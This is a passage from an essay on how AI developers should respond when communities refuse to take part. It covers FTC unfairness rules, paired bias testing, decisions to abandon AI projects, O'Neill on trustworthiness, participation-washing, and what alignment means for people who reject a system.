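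Some legal protections also work without consent or enrolment. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Whitney and Norman explain that a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over biased facial recognition. Under this test, it wouldn't matter whether the developer had trained the software on real faces or invented ones. But the FTC's power covers businesses, so it wouldn't help someone wrongly flagged by a government agency.

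A bank that wants to know how its software treats trans applicants can run a paired test. It writes 1,000 fictional applications and makes a copy of each, changing only one detail to suggest that the applicant is trans. If the software approves 60% of the originals and 52% of the copies, the bank has good evidence of a problem without learning anything about a real applicant. But these applications are also synthetic data, and the people who write them may not know which details matter in practice, so a pass is only weak evidence that the software has no problem.

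Protection of this kind works best for harms that most people would recognise, such as an unfair refusal or a dropped call. It can't reveal whether a community prefers blunt or warm answers, but the developer can let each user choose a tone and store the choice on the user's own device.

People also need a way to object when something goes wrong. Dosemagen argues in *When participation becomes raw material* that looking after a community's data now includes helping the community withhold participation or weigh the terms. She gives Colorado's Environmental Justice Ombudsperson as an example of an official who helps communities deal with institutions. A complaints office is useful to people who have refused a system only if they can reach it without opening an account or accepting the developer's terms. It should also take complaints from someone acting on their behalf.

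A developer that used complaints to train a model would be collecting feedback from a group that had refused to give it. The office that handles complaints should therefore promise to use them only to resolve them. Even then, many people who distrust the company won't write to it, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that they are content.

### Not building the system

If a group objects to the system itself, developers can answer the objection by dropping the system, but not by offering better data terms. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They drew six categories of reasons from earlier writing and compared them with real cases: ethical concerns, feedback from affected people and other stakeholders, technical and data problems, organisational politics, lack of resources,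 and legal worries.

Most of the cases came from a public database of AI controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 91 (about 4%) involved an abandoned system. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of these, and stakeholder feedback, such as public backlash or criticism from advocacy groups, in about half. Developers had released 77 of the systems before abandoning them.

A small survey of people who work on AI systems had very different results. Respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical and data problems came up in 14 of these 17 cases, and ethical concerns in three. Neither source is representative, since the database records scandals and only 28 practitioners gave usable answers. But companies rarely publicise the projects they drop, so the survey is probably the better guide to what happens before release.

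Groups that withhold data have some unexpected power. The listed reasons for abandoning a project include trouble collecting the desired data and datasets that are too small, so a group's refusal could help end a project even if nobody at the company shared its objections. Groups have less of this power when the developer can easily scrape or invent the data instead.

Developers sometimes revive an abandoned system or keep running it elsewhere. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh, and Malta revived a video surveillance programme years after stopping it. Several of the practitioners expected their organisations to return to a project once they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh want organisations to write down the conditions for restarting an abandoned project. A group that opposed the system should be able to see those conditions,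 because otherwise it may stop campaigning just before the work resumes.

Dropping a system isn't always best for the group. If 400 speakers of a language want dictation software and 600 don't want a company to have their voices, the company can build it with recordings from the 400, but the software might then be used to transcribe the 600's conversations too. The case for building it is reasonable if the company can keep it from being used for surveillance, but poor if customers want it for that purpose. A company that withdraws may also leave the work to a less careful one, although any company could use that excuse to justify building any system.

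### Trust and trustworthiness

Developers often respond to refusal by trying to build trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust is the wrong aim. In her view, people should trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, and trustworthiness depends on being honest, competent and reliable. If a campaign raises the share of a community that trusts a company from 40% to 70% while the company keeps selling the community's data to anyone who pays, the campaign puts another 30% of the community at risk.

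O'Neill also says that people can't make others trust them, but can give others usable evidence that they are trustworthy. One way is to make oneself vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back anything a customer doesn't like. A developer could promise to retrain its model at its own expense if a contributor withdraws, or to pay a fixed penalty if an outside auditor finds the data in the wrong place. Unlike a statement of values, both promises would cost the developer money if it broke its word or changed its mind.

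Some people will refuse even a trustworthy developer. Sheppard and colleagues note that, in the interviews with trans and nonbinary users of voice assistants, some were uncomfortable with being visible to developers at all. People can feel that way without misjudging the company, so a refusal doesn't prove that the developer has done something wrong.

### Participation as cover

A developer can also use the people who do take part to make a project look acceptable. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or solve puzzles to prove they are human are doing work for AI developers, often without being paid or even knowing it. In a consultation, people give opinions on a project that others control. Participation as justice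 requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. Sloane and colleagues warn developers against presenting work or consultation as justice.

Refusals make it easier for a developer to use consultation as cover, because the critics may be the ones who refuse. Suppose a company invites 20 members of a community to advise on a chatbot. Sixteen decline because they object to the company's contracts, and four accept and suggest improvements to the chatbot's tone. The company can then truthfully announce that it designed the chatbot with the community. An honest account would also include how many people declined, any reasons they gave, and what the four had the power to change.

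Outsiders can check whether the people a developer consulted had any power. A useful test is whether they could have stopped the project. Because critics can tell this kind of participation from cover, a developer can't fairly object that they will condemn it whether or not it consults anyone. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports of violence against women. The researchers were exploring AI tools that might improve such reporting, but they left open whether AI should have any role in it. Few companies could leave that question open for a product they had already promised to investors.

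Participants may also have good reasons to help with a project they can't stop, since a chatbot with a better tone may upset fewer people. The company wrongs the other 16 only if it treats the four participants' answers as theirs too.

### Alignment with people who reject a system

When people reject a system, their intentions, interests and values can conflict, so it is unclear what aligning the system with them would require. Suppose a man wants nothing to do with speech recognition, but his doctor uses it to dictate notes about him. If the software transcribes his dose correctly, it serves his interests, but using it still goes against his intention to keep his records away from such software and the value he places on privacy.

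If software benefits a person in one respect but he rejects it, saying both is more accurate than calling the software aligned with him. A developer could call it aligned on the grounds that interests matter most, but it would be relying on its own judgement of what is good for him, over his objection. If that were enough, a developer could describe any system as aligned with its opponents by claiming that they didn't understand their own interests.

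One objection is that every system affecting a whole city will have opponents, so no such system could be aligned with the city's people if a single person's rejection ruled out alignment. That is true if alignment has to hold for each person separately. Democracies deal with the same problem by giving opponents a vote, legal rights and a chance to reverse the decision later. A law can be legitimate even for people who hate it, and so could an AI system that a city adopts in the same way, though it still wouldn't match its opponents' values. A developer that releases a product on its own authority can't claim this legitimacy.

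It also matters whether the system acts on the people who reject it. Someone who never uses a chatbot is mostly unaffected by how it behaves, but a person an immigration agency is trying to find can't avoid the agency's software by declining to use it. The developer might say that the software should serve the agency's officers and is well aligned with them. That could be true, but the people the software flags would not learn from this claim how it will affect them. A developer that describes a system as aligned should therefore specify whom it is aligned with.

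When a group will not take part, a developer can still make narrower claims that people can check. If a community refuses to rate the developer's chatbot, the developer may not know what the community would like the chatbot to say. But if the community has publicly objected to police use, the developer can open its contracts to an auditor to show that it has no police customers.
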